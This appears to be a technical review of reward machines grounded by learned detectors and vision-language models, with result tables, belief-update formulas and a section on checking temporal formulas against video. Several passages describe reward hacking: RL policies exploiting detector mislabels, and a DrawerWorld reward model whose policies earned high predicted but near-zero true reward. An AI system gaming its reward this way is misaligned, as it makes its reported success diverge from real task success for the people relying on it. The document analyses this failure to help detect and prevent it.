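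FlatWorld's grounder has difficulty detecting whether the agent is close enough to a zone to count as inside it. If errors occur mostly at the edges, labels are often only slightly early or late, which would explain why 95 percent accuracy is enough for nearly perfect results on short tasks. But an early label can still make the agent turn away before entering the zone. On tasks with two parallel sequences, the agent did five points worse with the learned grounder than with the true labels.

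All the test formulas use the same propositions as the training formulas, and every proposition is about the agent's location. Pannacci and colleagues leave noisy observations and other kinds of propositions to future work.

### Labels instead of outcomes

Ground-Compose-Reinforce starts from recorded episodes that include the correct value of every proposition at every step. A neural network learns to predict these values, with a separate yes-or-no output for each proposition, so "red" and "triangle" can both be true of the same cell. Given a new reward machine, the system runs the network on each state the agent visits and passes the predicted label to the machine. The policy learns from the resulting rewards, without access to the true rewards or labels.

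Li and colleagues used two environments. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colors. They collected 5,000 episodes there, each with 100 steps of random actions. In DrawerWorld, a simulated robot gripper can handle two drawers and three boxes. Eleven propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the gripper has lifted, and which box is in which drawer. The researchers operated this robot by hand for 350 episodes and deliberately handled no more than one box in each.

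These datasets contain few episodes but many labels. GeoGrid's has 500,000 labeled states, or 2.5 million yes-or-no values, and in one DrawerWorld episode the robot holds the red box for 736 steps. A hand-written labeling function produced all the labels. Pannacci and colleagues' simulator also needs true labels to compute outcomes. Both experiments therefore depend on a labeling function, even though neither agent has access to one.

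Outside a simulator, the two systems would require different work from people. Judging outcomes takes one verdict per episode, but the judge has to follow the whole formula and, in Pannacci and colleagues' setup, identify the step at which the outcome became certain. Labeling states means answering simpler questions, but many more of them. Neither paper tests the effect of mistakes in these verdicts or labels.

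Pannacci and colleagues' policy can attempt a new formula immediately, whereas Ground-Compose-Reinforce reuses only the detectors and progress estimates. It trains a new policy for each task, and this training took between 2.5 and 20 million steps.

### Combining progress estimates

In DrawerWorld, random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box, so an agent that receives rewards only from the machine has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues add estimates of how close the agent is to making each proposition true:

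V(x) = the expected value of γ^k,

where k is the number of steps until x becomes true if the agent acts as well as possible. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, V(x) is 0.91 for a proposition three steps away and 0.74 for one ten steps away. In GeoGrid, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm estimates these values from the recorded episodes. In DrawerWorld, a network predicts how soon each proposition became true in the recordings, which worked better with so little data.

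The system learns one value for each proposition and one for its negation, which makes ten values for GeoGrid's five propositions. Those five propositions can form about 4.3 billion logically different conditions, so learning a value for each condition is impossible. Instead, Li and colleagues combine the basic values with the Gödel rules from fuzzy logic:

V(x and y) ≈ the smaller of V(x) and V(y)

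V(x or y) ≈ the larger of V(x) and V(y)

The minimum can overstate progress because the two parts of an "and" may be easy to satisfy separately but hard to satisfy together. Suppose the agent is two steps from a red circle, three steps from a blue triangle and ten steps from the red triangle it needs. The value is 0.94 for "red" and 0.91 for "triangle", so the estimate for "red and triangle" is 0.91, whereas the correct value is 0.74. The estimate can even be positive for an impossible condition, such as the red box being in both drawers. The estimate is never too low, since the agent cannot reach a red triangle without also reaching something red and a triangle.

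The maximum is exact if nothing in the environment is random, because the quickest way to satisfy "x or y" is to go for whichever is closer. With randomness, it can be too low rather than too high. If a coin lands on heads or tails at every step, "heads or tails" becomes true after one step and has a value of 0.97, while "heads" and "tails" each have a value of 0.94.

To estimate progress on a whole task from environment state s and machine state u, the system takes the best transition out of u:

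V(s, u) ≈ the largest value of V(φ) × (r + γ v(u′)).

Here φ is the condition for the transition, r is its reward, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state. The system calculates v from the machine alone, and for GeoGrid it discounts each transition as if it took ten steps. If the task is to reach the red, green and blue triangles in that order, v is 0.54 after the first triangle. The agent in the example gets an estimate of 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.54, or about 0.48, but with the correct distance to the red triangle it would get 0.39. The formula also ignores other transitions that a route might trigger. For example, the shortest path to a blue circle might cross a forbidden triangle.

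The agent receives extra reward when the estimate rises and loses reward when it falls. An overestimate can therefore penalize a correct move. For example, the estimate may fall at first when the agent leaves the nearby red circle and blue triangle for the red triangle.

With the standard form of shaping, γV′ − V, such errors can slow down learning but do not change which policy is best. Li and colleagues left out the discount factor and used V′ − V because it performed significantly better in all cases, but this version loses some of the theoretical guarantees. For example, an agent that gains 0.1 by moving closer and loses 0.1 by moving back one step later comes out slightly ahead, because the later loss is discounted to 0.097. Li and colleagues do not report agents doing this.

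### Seven new tasks

Li and colleagues compared their system with three methods that learn whole tasks from the same data. One imitates recorded actions given an LTL description of the episode. Another imitates the episodes that earned a positive return on the test tasks. The third learns to predict the test tasks' rewards from the history of observations, then trains a policy on those predictions. The last two had an advantage because their training used information about the test tasks.

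The table shows average returns according to the true labels. The "machine-state shaping" agents used the same detectors but measured progress only by the state of the reward machine.

| Task | Best recorded episode | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Machine-state shaping | No shaping | Best of the three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
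| Repeat that sequence | 3 | 5.36 | 5.27 | 4.68 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects, with the colors in order | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Reach three colors in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up each box in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

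The progress estimates were essential in DrawerWorld but made little difference in GeoGrid, where simpler shaping worked about as well. The GeoGrid results therefore provide little evidence about how much harm the minimum's overestimates can do, and no experiment isolates that effect.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the reward machines from English descriptions. OpenAI's o3 model produced a correct machine in all five attempts at each GeoGrid task. GPT-4o did so for three of the tasks, but each of its five machines for the six-object task had one wrong transition. The models had no access to the environment, because the detectors connect the symbols to the world.

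### When the policy leaves the recorded data

Picking up all three boxes is a new behavior, since no recorded episode involves handling more than one. The detector can still label each state correctly because it processes one state at a time, while the reward machine keeps track of the order. Li and colleagues argue that the data therefore has to cover the states the agent will encounter, but not the sequences in which they occur. Because the recordings started with boxes and drawers in random positions, many states in the new task resemble ones in the data.

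This argument fails if the policy finds a kind of state absent from the recordings. For example, the gripper might wedge a box against a drawer in a way that the detector labels as "lifted". The detector stays fixed while the policy trains, and no true reward corrects it, so the policy would learn to keep wedging the box. In Pannacci and colleagues' system, a mislabeled state earns no reward because the rewards are true. The grounder also keeps training on the policy's own episodes, so it may correct the mistake.

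Li and colleagues found no such exploitation of the proposition detectors. In every task, higher reward according to the detectors came with higher true reward, and in GeoGrid the two matched almost perfectly. Holding the red box is a demanding test because each step labeled "lifted" earns a reward of 1, so a policy could collect reward for the whole episode by exploiting a single detector error. The policy actually held the box for about twice as long as the best recording. But DrawerWorld's detector receives the positions of objects as numbers, and GeoGrid's images identify the color and shape in each cell directly. A detector that works from camera images would have to distinguish many more states that look alike.

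In DrawerWorld, the method that predicts rewards for whole tasks led to reward hacking. Its policies received high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. The reward model had to evaluate entire histories, and the data contained no successful history for the task of picking up each box. Without true labels for the new episodes, the policies would have appeared successful.

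## A vision-language model as the labeling function

Ground-Compose-Reinforce needed half a million labeled states to learn five propositions in a simple grid. RM-VLM, developed by Parac, Ardon, Ziakas and Russo, instead queries a general-purpose vision-language model about whether each proposition is true in recorded images. A language model can also write the propositions and the reward machine from an English description of the task. This removes most of the hand labeling, but in one of their environments the vision-language model's labels for whether a window was open were barely better than chance.

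### Earlier rewards from vision-language models

RM-VLM builds on earlier work that used vision-language models as a source of reward. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) scored how well an image matched a description of the goal compared with other descriptions, and gave a reward when the score passed a threshold. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) instead trained the Flamingo model to answer whether a task had succeeded. Their detector handled new wording and visual conditions better than task-specific reward models did, but they wanted a thorough study of its false positives and false negatives before anyone used it to train policies. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), agents that received false positive rewards did worse than an agent that got no reward for following instructions.

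A yes-or-no verdict on the whole task gives an agent little guidance during the task. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a model to estimate the percentage of the task that is complete at each frame of a video. When the frames are in order, models tend to produce steadily rising numbers whatever the video shows. GVL therefore shuffles all the frames except the first, so that the model has to judge each one by its content. Ma and colleagues score the estimates on an expert's video by computing the rank correlation between the estimated values and the true order of the frames. A score of 1 means that the estimates rise throughout the video.

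### From an English task to labeled images

In RM-VLM, a language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and lists the propositions they require. For each task, it then writes a small reward machine for every part the agent can do independently, and the system combines these into one machine. The prompt includes physical facts (e.g. a drawer must be unlocked before it can open) and an instruction to build them into the machine. A machine for opening a drawer can then have the states "locked", "closed" (but unlocked) and "open", even if the task description doesn't mention a lock.

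The same model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, also labels the images. Each query covers one proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?", and includes a description of the scene. In two of the three test environments, it also includes one reference image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) provides some evidence that reference images help. They substantially improved a model's accuracy on 20 images of a robot opening a faucet, including ten failures in which the arm was nearly in position but had not touched the faucet.

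Labeling one environment's recordings took between about 30 and 125 GPU-hours, so querying the large model at every step of an agent's training would take too much compute. Parac, Ardon and colleagues instead train a small neural network to reproduce the large model's labels, and use it as the detector when the agent acts.

### Combining a report with the machine state

The simpler inference methods in the gold mine and kitchen tests used only the detector's output. RM-VLM also uses the detector's error rates and the labels that each machine state makes likely. It combines them in a transition-emission matrix:

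C[u, u′, L̃] = Σ P(L | u) · 1[δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

The sum runs over every possible true label L. P(L | u) is the probability of L when the machine is in state u. The middle term is 1 if L would move the machine from u to u′, and 0 otherwise. P(L̃ | L) is the probability that the detector reports L̃ when the truth is L. It is a product with one factor for each proposition. If the proposition is true, the factor is the true positive rate when the detector reports it and 1 minus that rate when it doesn't. If the proposition is false, the factor is calculated the same way from the false positive rate.

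The new belief in state u′ is

ũₜ[u′] = Σᵤ ũₜ₋₁[u] · C[u, u′, L̃] / N,

where N makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the detector for "drawer open" has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The machine is in "closed", where the chance that the drawer is open at the next step is 0.05. The detector correctly reports an open drawer with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and falsely reports one with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. After one such report, the belief in "open" is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 0.32. If the machine is certainly in "locked", the chance that the drawer is open at the next step is 0, so the belief in "open" is still 0 after the report.

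The table continues the example on the assumption that an open drawer has a 0.95 chance of still being open at the next step.

| Detector output | Belief in "open" |
|---|---|
| One report, starting from "closed" | 0.32 |
| One report, then no report | 0.05 |
| Two reports in a row | 0.82 |
| Three reports in a row | 0.97 |
| Any number of reports while the drawer is known to be locked | 0 |

In the second row, the missing report lowers the belief, whereas Prob-IRM's belief would have stayed at 0.32. If the drawer were open, the detector would report it at the next step 86 percent of the time, so a missing report is evidence against "open". This correction works only if the proposition describes a lasting state. If the machine instead records an event, such as the agent stepping on a key's cell, later images look the same whether or not it happened, so the update cannot correct a false report.

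Errors with a common cause remain a problem, as with the simpler methods. If the same shadow makes a closed drawer look open in three frames, the belief that the drawer is open still rises to 0.97.

A language model also supplies the probabilities P(L | u). For each machine state and each lasting proposition, it answers whether the proposition is true when the machine enters the state and whether a single action could change its truth value. The four combinations of answers give probabilities of 1, 1 − ε, ε and 0. In the drawer environment, ε is 0.005. With that value, the first report in the example would raise the belief only to about 0.04.

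Rules about which propositions occur together can also expose an error. In an example from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the agent has to reach something red in a grid where every object has both a color and a shape. The detector has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The belief that the agent has reached a red object is 6 percent if the detector reports "red" without a shape, and 84 percent if it reports both "red" and "circle".

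### Reward from an uncertain machine state

Prob-IRM rewards a rise in the belief that the task is done, which does not work for a task that repeats. After each lap of "red triangle, green triangle, blue triangle", the machine returns to its starting state, so the belief alone doesn't show how many laps the agent has completed. RM-VLM also keeps a value αₜ[u] for each state, which is the total reward that the machine is expected to have paid so far if it is now in u. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the overall expectation:

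rₜ = Σᵤ ũₜ[u] αₜ[u] − Σᵤ ũₜ₋₁[u] αₜ₋₁[u]

When the belief is certain, this equals the ordinary reward from the machine.

Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 when the drawer opens and subtracts 1 when it closes. In the table's second row, the agent receives 0.32 after the report and loses 0.27 at the next step. Before discounting, the rewards over an episode always add up to the final expectation, so an agent gains little from a false alarm if later frames correct it, but keeps nearly all the reward if they repeat it.

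RM-VLM adds shaping rewards for progress through the machine. An optional version also uses GVL to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and combines these estimates using the minimum and maximum, as in Ground-Compose-Reinforce. The estimates made little difference to final performance, and they did not speed up learning in two of the GeoGrid tasks. The researchers attribute the lack of speedup to the minimum overestimating progress.

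### Results in three environments

Parac, Ardon and colleagues used GeoGrid, the grid of colored shapes from the previous section, and two harder environments. In OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock the drawer and the window. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the agent sees a room in first person and collects colored balls and boxes. The policies in the table learned offline, from recorded episodes only. They used Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher reward.

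The comparison includes plain imitation and two agents whose rewards came from questions about the entire task. One used GVL's progress estimates, and the other used the model's judgment of when the task was complete. The last column shows RM-VLM with true labels.

| Task | Imitation | Whole-task progress | Whole-task success | RM-VLM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: three triangles in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
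| GeoGrid: repeat that sequence | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: all six objects, colors in order | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: three colors, avoiding triangles | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OGBench: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OGBench: close both, then lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| OGBench: cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
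| OGBench: cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld: all six objects, colors in order | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: three balls, avoiding boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The figures are success rates averaged over five runs, except in the repeated task, where they are completed laps as a share of those completed with true labels. Replacing true labels with the model's labels barely lowers these figures in 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception is Close+Lock, the task of closing and locking the drawer and window.

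### Why separate questions work better

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested in GeoGrid whether GVL estimates progress more accurately when a task is split into simpler questions. For "reach a red object or a triangle", the rank correlation was 0.931 with a single question and 0.944 with one question for each part, so splitting the question made no clear difference.

Memory made a large difference to GVL's score on shuffled frames. In the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", an image of the agent on an empty cell doesn't show whether it has already been to the triangle, and GVL scored only 0.541. The score rose to 0.878 when the researchers altered the environment so that visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.986 when they used the model's own labels to split each episode at the triangle and estimated progress on the two parts separately. A reward machine provides this memory without changing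 the environment.

In OGBench-Scene, RM-VLM's advantage over a single success signal more likely comes from its intermediate rewards than from memory, because an open drawer or a closed window remains visible. The correlation tests don't cover that environment. The comparison also favors RM-VLM because its agents had machines written by experts, while the other agents had only the English command.

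### Label accuracy by proposition

Gemma's labels were 99.6 percent accurate in GeoGrid, and the small network trained on them was almost perfect. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the propositions are pickup events. Gemma searched whole episodes for the frame in which each object disappeared, and the system matched that frame to a nearby pickup action. This method found 97 percent of the events, and 99 percent of those it reported were real.

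Accuracy in OGBench-Scene depended heavily on the proposition. The false positive rates below follow from the figures that Parac, Ardon and colleagues report.

| Proposition | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98% | 1% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 96% | 2% | 97.0% |
| Cube in drawer | 98% | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Drawer open | 90% | 33% | 74.6% |
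| Window fully open | 40% | 30% | 59.0% |

The window is fully open in 36 percent of the frames, so a detector that always answered "no" would be 64 percent accurate, better than the model. The setup made the accurately labeled propositions easier to label. Handles turn red when locked, and the prompt includes the rule that the cube must be in the drawer if it isn't visible. The robot's arm is also transparent in the images, so it hides less of the scene than a real arm would.

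Surprisingly, agents opened the window reliably with this detector. This may be because offline training uses the labels only to rank actions already in the recordings. Errors that favor no particular action can then average out over a million recorded steps.

The belief update also mattered. The next table compares it with the Naive method and Independent Belief Updating (IBU) on the same model's labels.

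| OGBench task | Naive | IBU | Full belief update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Naive and IBU used simpler machines than the third method, without the extra states for unlocking, so the table shows the combined benefit of the update and those extra states.

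Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute the low score on Close+Lock to the model's difficulty recognizing a closed drawer and window. The choice of learning algorithm also affects success. Switching to Flow Q-Learning, with the same kind of labels, raised success on Close+Lock to 0.92 but lowered it on the two cube tasks to 0.61 and 0.47.

A test with artificial noise in GeoGrid gives a cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same machine. The researchers flipped each proposition's true label with a fixed probability, independently at every step, during both training and testing.

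| Chance of a flip | Six objects: Naive / IBU / full | Avoiding triangles: Naive / IBU / full |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 / 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 / 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.80 / 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 / 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 / 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.59 / 0.79 |

With five propositions, a 2 percent chance of flipping each one means about one label in ten contains an error. The full update does best under noise, but this noise matches its assumption of independent errors at known rates. In a further test on the six-object task, the researchers gave it the wrong rates. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate reduced success by only 0.02 at 2 percent noise, but at 5 percent success fell to zero because the belief became too spread out for the agent to learn from.

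### What the training setup leaves untested

Experts wrote the propositions, machines and label probabilities used to train the policies, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the language model's versions separately. Using its own propositions, the language model produced an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six machines were malformed. With the experts' propositions, it succeeded every time. These results are encouraging, but a generated proposition may be harder to recognize in an image. In GeoGrid, for example, the language model preferred six propositions for specific objects to the experts' three colors and two shapes. The accuracy figures cover only the experts' version.

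RM-VLM still needs some true labels to estimate the detector's error rates. The researchers also used success in periodic tests to choose which saved version of each policy to report. If a policy had begun to exploit label errors late in training, this choice could have hidden the resulting drop in success.

The more important gap concerns policies that can search for the detector's errors. An agent that learns offline cannot try an unusual movement and discover that the detector mistakes it for success. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained agents online for ten million steps, and those with a detector based on Gemma's labels did as well as those with a detector based on true labels. But they ran this test only in GeoGrid, where the detector was almost always right, so there were hardly any errors to find. An online test in OGBench-Scene would be much harder, because the detector labels the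 window as fully open in about 30 percent of the frames where it isn't. Work on optimization against visual rewards suggests that a policy would find and exploit such errors.

### Accuracy on other robots

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot manipulation attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real-world. Each detector received the instruction and images or video of the attempt, and judged whether it had succeeded. Detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing gives 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B, the labeler in RM-VLM, with 0.75. The only other general-purpose models tested were GPT-4o and three small Qwen models, so 0.77 is not an upper limit for current systems.

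On the same scale, Gemma's labels in OGBench-Scene score about 0.99 for the cube, 0.79 for the open drawer and 0.55 for the open window. The spread is similar in FailBench, where Gemma scored 0.95 on one source but 0.58 on assembly tasks that require precise contact. No model exceeded 0.60 on those tasks. Detectors do well when an object's movement reveals the outcome. Judging whether a peg is fully inserted may depend on a few dozen pixels, and cropping the video to the relevant area raised Gemini's average by only 2.3 points.

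FailBench scores judgments of whole attempts, so its results are not error rates for individual propositions, but they give a rough sense of how much one report should change a belief. If the true positive and true negative rates were both 0.77, a single report that a drawer is open would raise the estimated probability that it is open from 0.05 to 0.15. More reports would help only if their errors were independent. Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma tended to interpret ambiguous evidence as success in its written reasoning, which could produce the same false report in every frame of an unclear view.

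They also found that training a model specifically to detect robot failures does not solve the problem. All five such detectors did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tried to reduce false positives by changing the instruction given to the model, Qwen3-VL, without changing its weights. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a plain task instruction. A second model repeatedly rewrites it, and the system keeps a new version if it improves Qwen3-VL's answers on a few demonstrations. Each demonstration provides many test clips, which all start at its beginning and end at different steps.

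In PickPlace-Can, where a robot arm has to move a can to its place, optimizing the instruction on three demonstrations had the following effect:

| Instruction | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% |
| Optimized | 68.8% | 0% |

True positives are lost because the scoring rule adds the true negative rate to only one hundredth of the true positive rate. The original instruction scores 0.749 and the optimized one scores 1.007. An instruction that made the model always answer "no" would score 1.000, nearly as high, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

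The trade was worthwhile in their experiments. In PickPlace-Can and other simulated tasks, policies trained with the optimized instruction succeeded more often than those trained with the original. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the optimized instruction led to about the same success rate as a hand-written success criterion. The rewards came once per episode, so a missed success mainly withheld a reward that the robot could earn later, whereas a failure labeled as a success taught it the wrong behavior.

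The optimized instructions sometimes described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because of how it looked next to the gripper, and this wording gave more reliable answers than calling it blue. Such an instruction may stop working if the camera or lighting changes.

The false positive rate of 0 also comes from the clips that the search used to choose the instruction. Those clips show unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, and none shows a can dropped beside its target. If an engineer entered this rate in RM-VLM's belief update, a single report would count as proof of success wherever the machine allowed it.

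## Checking temporal formulas against video

A temporal formula can also be used to search a finished recording. An engineer testing a self-driving car might want every scene in which children are near a school zone sign, up to the point where the car leaves the zone. A detector labels the frames, and a program finds the stretches of video whose labels satisfy the formula. The labels can't affect what the camera recorded, whereas a robot whose reward depends on the labels can learn behavior that triggers the detector's mistakes.

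Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024) introduced a system of this kind, NSVS-TL, in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*. Members of the same group later adapted it to score AI-generated videos and to answer questions about long videos. These systems apply the formula only after training, whereas *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) turns such formulas into training rewards.

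### From a query to a probability

The first step is to split the query into propositions and a formula. Choi and colleagues write the school zone query as

(school zone sign and children) until (not school zone sign).

In the later systems, a language model translates an English sentence into the formula. An object detector or a vision-language model (VLM) scores each proposition in each frame or short window of frames. If the scorer is a VLM, the system prompts it with a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of the answer as the score. A calibration step converts the scores into probabilities.

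From these, the system builds a probabilistic automaton, which is a state machine whose transitions have probabilities. Each frame gets one state for every combination of true and false propositions, so two propositions produce four states per frame. The probability of entering a state is the product of the probabilities of its propositions' truth values. If frame 2 has a probability of 0.6 for "person" and 0.2 for "car", the state "person, no car" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This calculation treats the propositions within a frame as independent. It also treats the frames as independent, because the result is the same whatever state the automaton was in at frame 1. Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, then computes the total probability of the paths that satisfy the formula.

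In this example, the query "a person appears, then a car" requires the car to appear in a later frame than the person. The last three columns show the probability of each stage of the query after each frame.

| Frame | Person | Car | No person yet | Person seen, no car since | Query satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 0.804 |

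At frame 2, multiplying the 0.90 in "person seen" by the car probability of 0.2 gives 0.18. Frame 3 adds 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.624, for a total of 0.804. The car score in frame 1 comes too early to affect the result, and the person score in frame 3 comes too late. If a mannequin caused both of the high person scores, the frames would not be independent and the result would be too high, as with the repeated digs in the gold mine.

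### What calibration can and cannot fix

A detector is calibrated if, among all the frames where it gives a proposition 0.7, the proposition is true in about 70 percent. Raw scores often don't have this property, so Choi and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each detector:

z(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(y − y₀)))

Here y is the raw score, k sets how steep the curve is, and y₀ sets its midpoint. Scores below a chosen lower cutoff become 0, and scores above a chosen upper cutoff become 1.

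The lower cutoff matters in long videos, where tiny false probabilities for "car" would otherwise add up over thousands of frames, as false alarms do for "eventually key". But the cutoff also removes weak evidence of real events. In their paper on *NeuS-QA*, a system for answering questions about long videos, Shah, Sharan and colleagues (2025) report that a single missed detection can make the whole formula fail. This happens most often when the visual cue is subtle, hidden or brief.

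A calibration curve cannot separate frames that have the same raw score. If a detector gives 0.6 both to real children and to children on a billboard, calibration can map 0.6 to a different probability, but both will get the same one.

Fitting the curve requires examples with known answers, and these may not resemble the footage. Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, present NeuS-V, which scores how well a generated video matches its prompt. They calibrated its VLM on 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions, some of them mismatched by taking the caption from another photograph. Photographs don't show movement, and a caption from another photograph, such as one about surfing paired with a kitchen, is usually easy to reject because it is rarely close to correct.

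As with the coffee sensor, the probability a score should map to also depends on how common the proposition is. If the proposition is true in half the calibration examples, a score that correctly maps to 90 percent there should map to only about 8 percent in a recording where the proposition is true in 1 percent of frames.

Choi and colleagues' tests show that performance can depend heavily on the footage. They made synthetic videos by stitching together photographs, and labeled driving videos from two public datasets, Waymo and NuScenes. The table shows F1 scores for finding the frames that satisfy "A until B".

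| Detector | Stitched photographs | Waymo | NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8x (large) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The large YOLO model and Mask R-CNN score nearly the same on the synthetic videos but very differently on driving footage, so the synthetic results are little help in choosing between them for driving. The scores combine detection errors with calibration errors, and the table doesn't separate them, so the cause of the drop on driving footage is unclear.

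### Compared with asking one model

To measure the automaton's contribution separately from the detector's, Choi and colleagues gave language models the same frame-by-frame detections as text and asked which frames satisfied the formula. The models did reasonably well on single-event queries, but on more complex events, NSVS-TL's F1 score was 9 to 15 percent higher than GPT-4's.

The next test used videos in which event A continues from the start until event B at the end. GPT-3.5's performance had deteriorated by 500 seconds, and GPT-4's dropped sharply from about 1,000 seconds. NSVS-TL stayed consistent up to 2,400 seconds. Longer videos are not a problem for the automaton because its current state records that A has held so far, while a language model has to work this out from an ever longer list. Models that processed the video itself also became less accurate as clips got longer. All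 of these models are now old, so the lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Shah and colleagues tested questions such as "After the man boarded the plane and sat down, what did he grab?" Their system finds the segment in which he boards and sits down, extends it to include what comes next, and passes it to a VLM, which picks an answer. The baseline is the same VLM given frames sampled evenly from the whole video. These are the results on the four question types in LongVideoBench that depend most on the order of events.

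| Model that answers | Whole video | Segment found with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 58.3% |
| Aria | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.1% | 58.8% |

The gain is a net figure. The shorter segment corrected GPT-4o's answers to 18 percent of the questions but turned right answers into wrong ones on about 10 percent. On CinePile, a set of questions about film scenes, Qwen2.5-VL improved only from 50.7 to 53.7 percent.

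Shah and colleagues also tried leaving out the formula and asking a VLM directly whether each segment was relevant. For videos of up to ten minutes, accuracy was 61.3 percent with the formula and 42.7 percent without it. For videos of ten minutes to an hour, the figures were 56.9 and 38.8 percent. Both methods lost about four points on the longer videos, so the formula's advantage stayed at 18 to 19 points. The version without a formula was a weak baseline, since it did worse overall than each of the four models did when given frames from the whole video.

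The method is slow because it sends the VLM a separate query for each proposition in each window. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuS-QA averages 1,206 queries per video and takes about 16 minutes to process an hour-long video. The paper's faster version first uses CLIP, a small model that matches images to text, to discard frames unrelated to any proposition. It then skips frames that look nearly the same as an earlier one and checks all the propositions for a window in a single pass. This reduces the average to 56 queries and the time for an hour-long video to 64 seconds.

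The faster labeling lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.9 to 60.2 percent. Accuracy rose to 67.1 percent when the system stopped sending the answering model the uneventful stretches between the relevant events. The same answering model, InternVL2.5-8B, scored 59.6 percent when given frames from the whole video. Most of the gain over ordinary prompting thus came from choosing better frames for the final answer, not from better labels.

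Skipping frames also affects what the formula means. Liang and colleagues mark every proposition as false in the discarded frames. A check of "eventually car" can therefore miss a car that appears only in those frames. For "always not car", a frame that the VLM never examined counts as evidence that there was no car.

Sharan and colleagues tested whether NeuS-V's scores for generated videos agree with people's judgments. They had four video generators each produce a video for every one of 160 prompts, and asked 20 people to rate how well the videos matched the prompts, ignoring visual quality. The correlation between NeuS-V's scores and the human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the generator. Asking a VLM a list of questions about the prompt, without a formula, gave weaker correlations. But that comparison used different VLMs from the one in NeuS-V, so the formula may not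 fully explain the difference. The choice of VLM also matters. When NeuS-V used Llama 3.2, which remained overconfident after calibration, no correlation exceeded 0.16.

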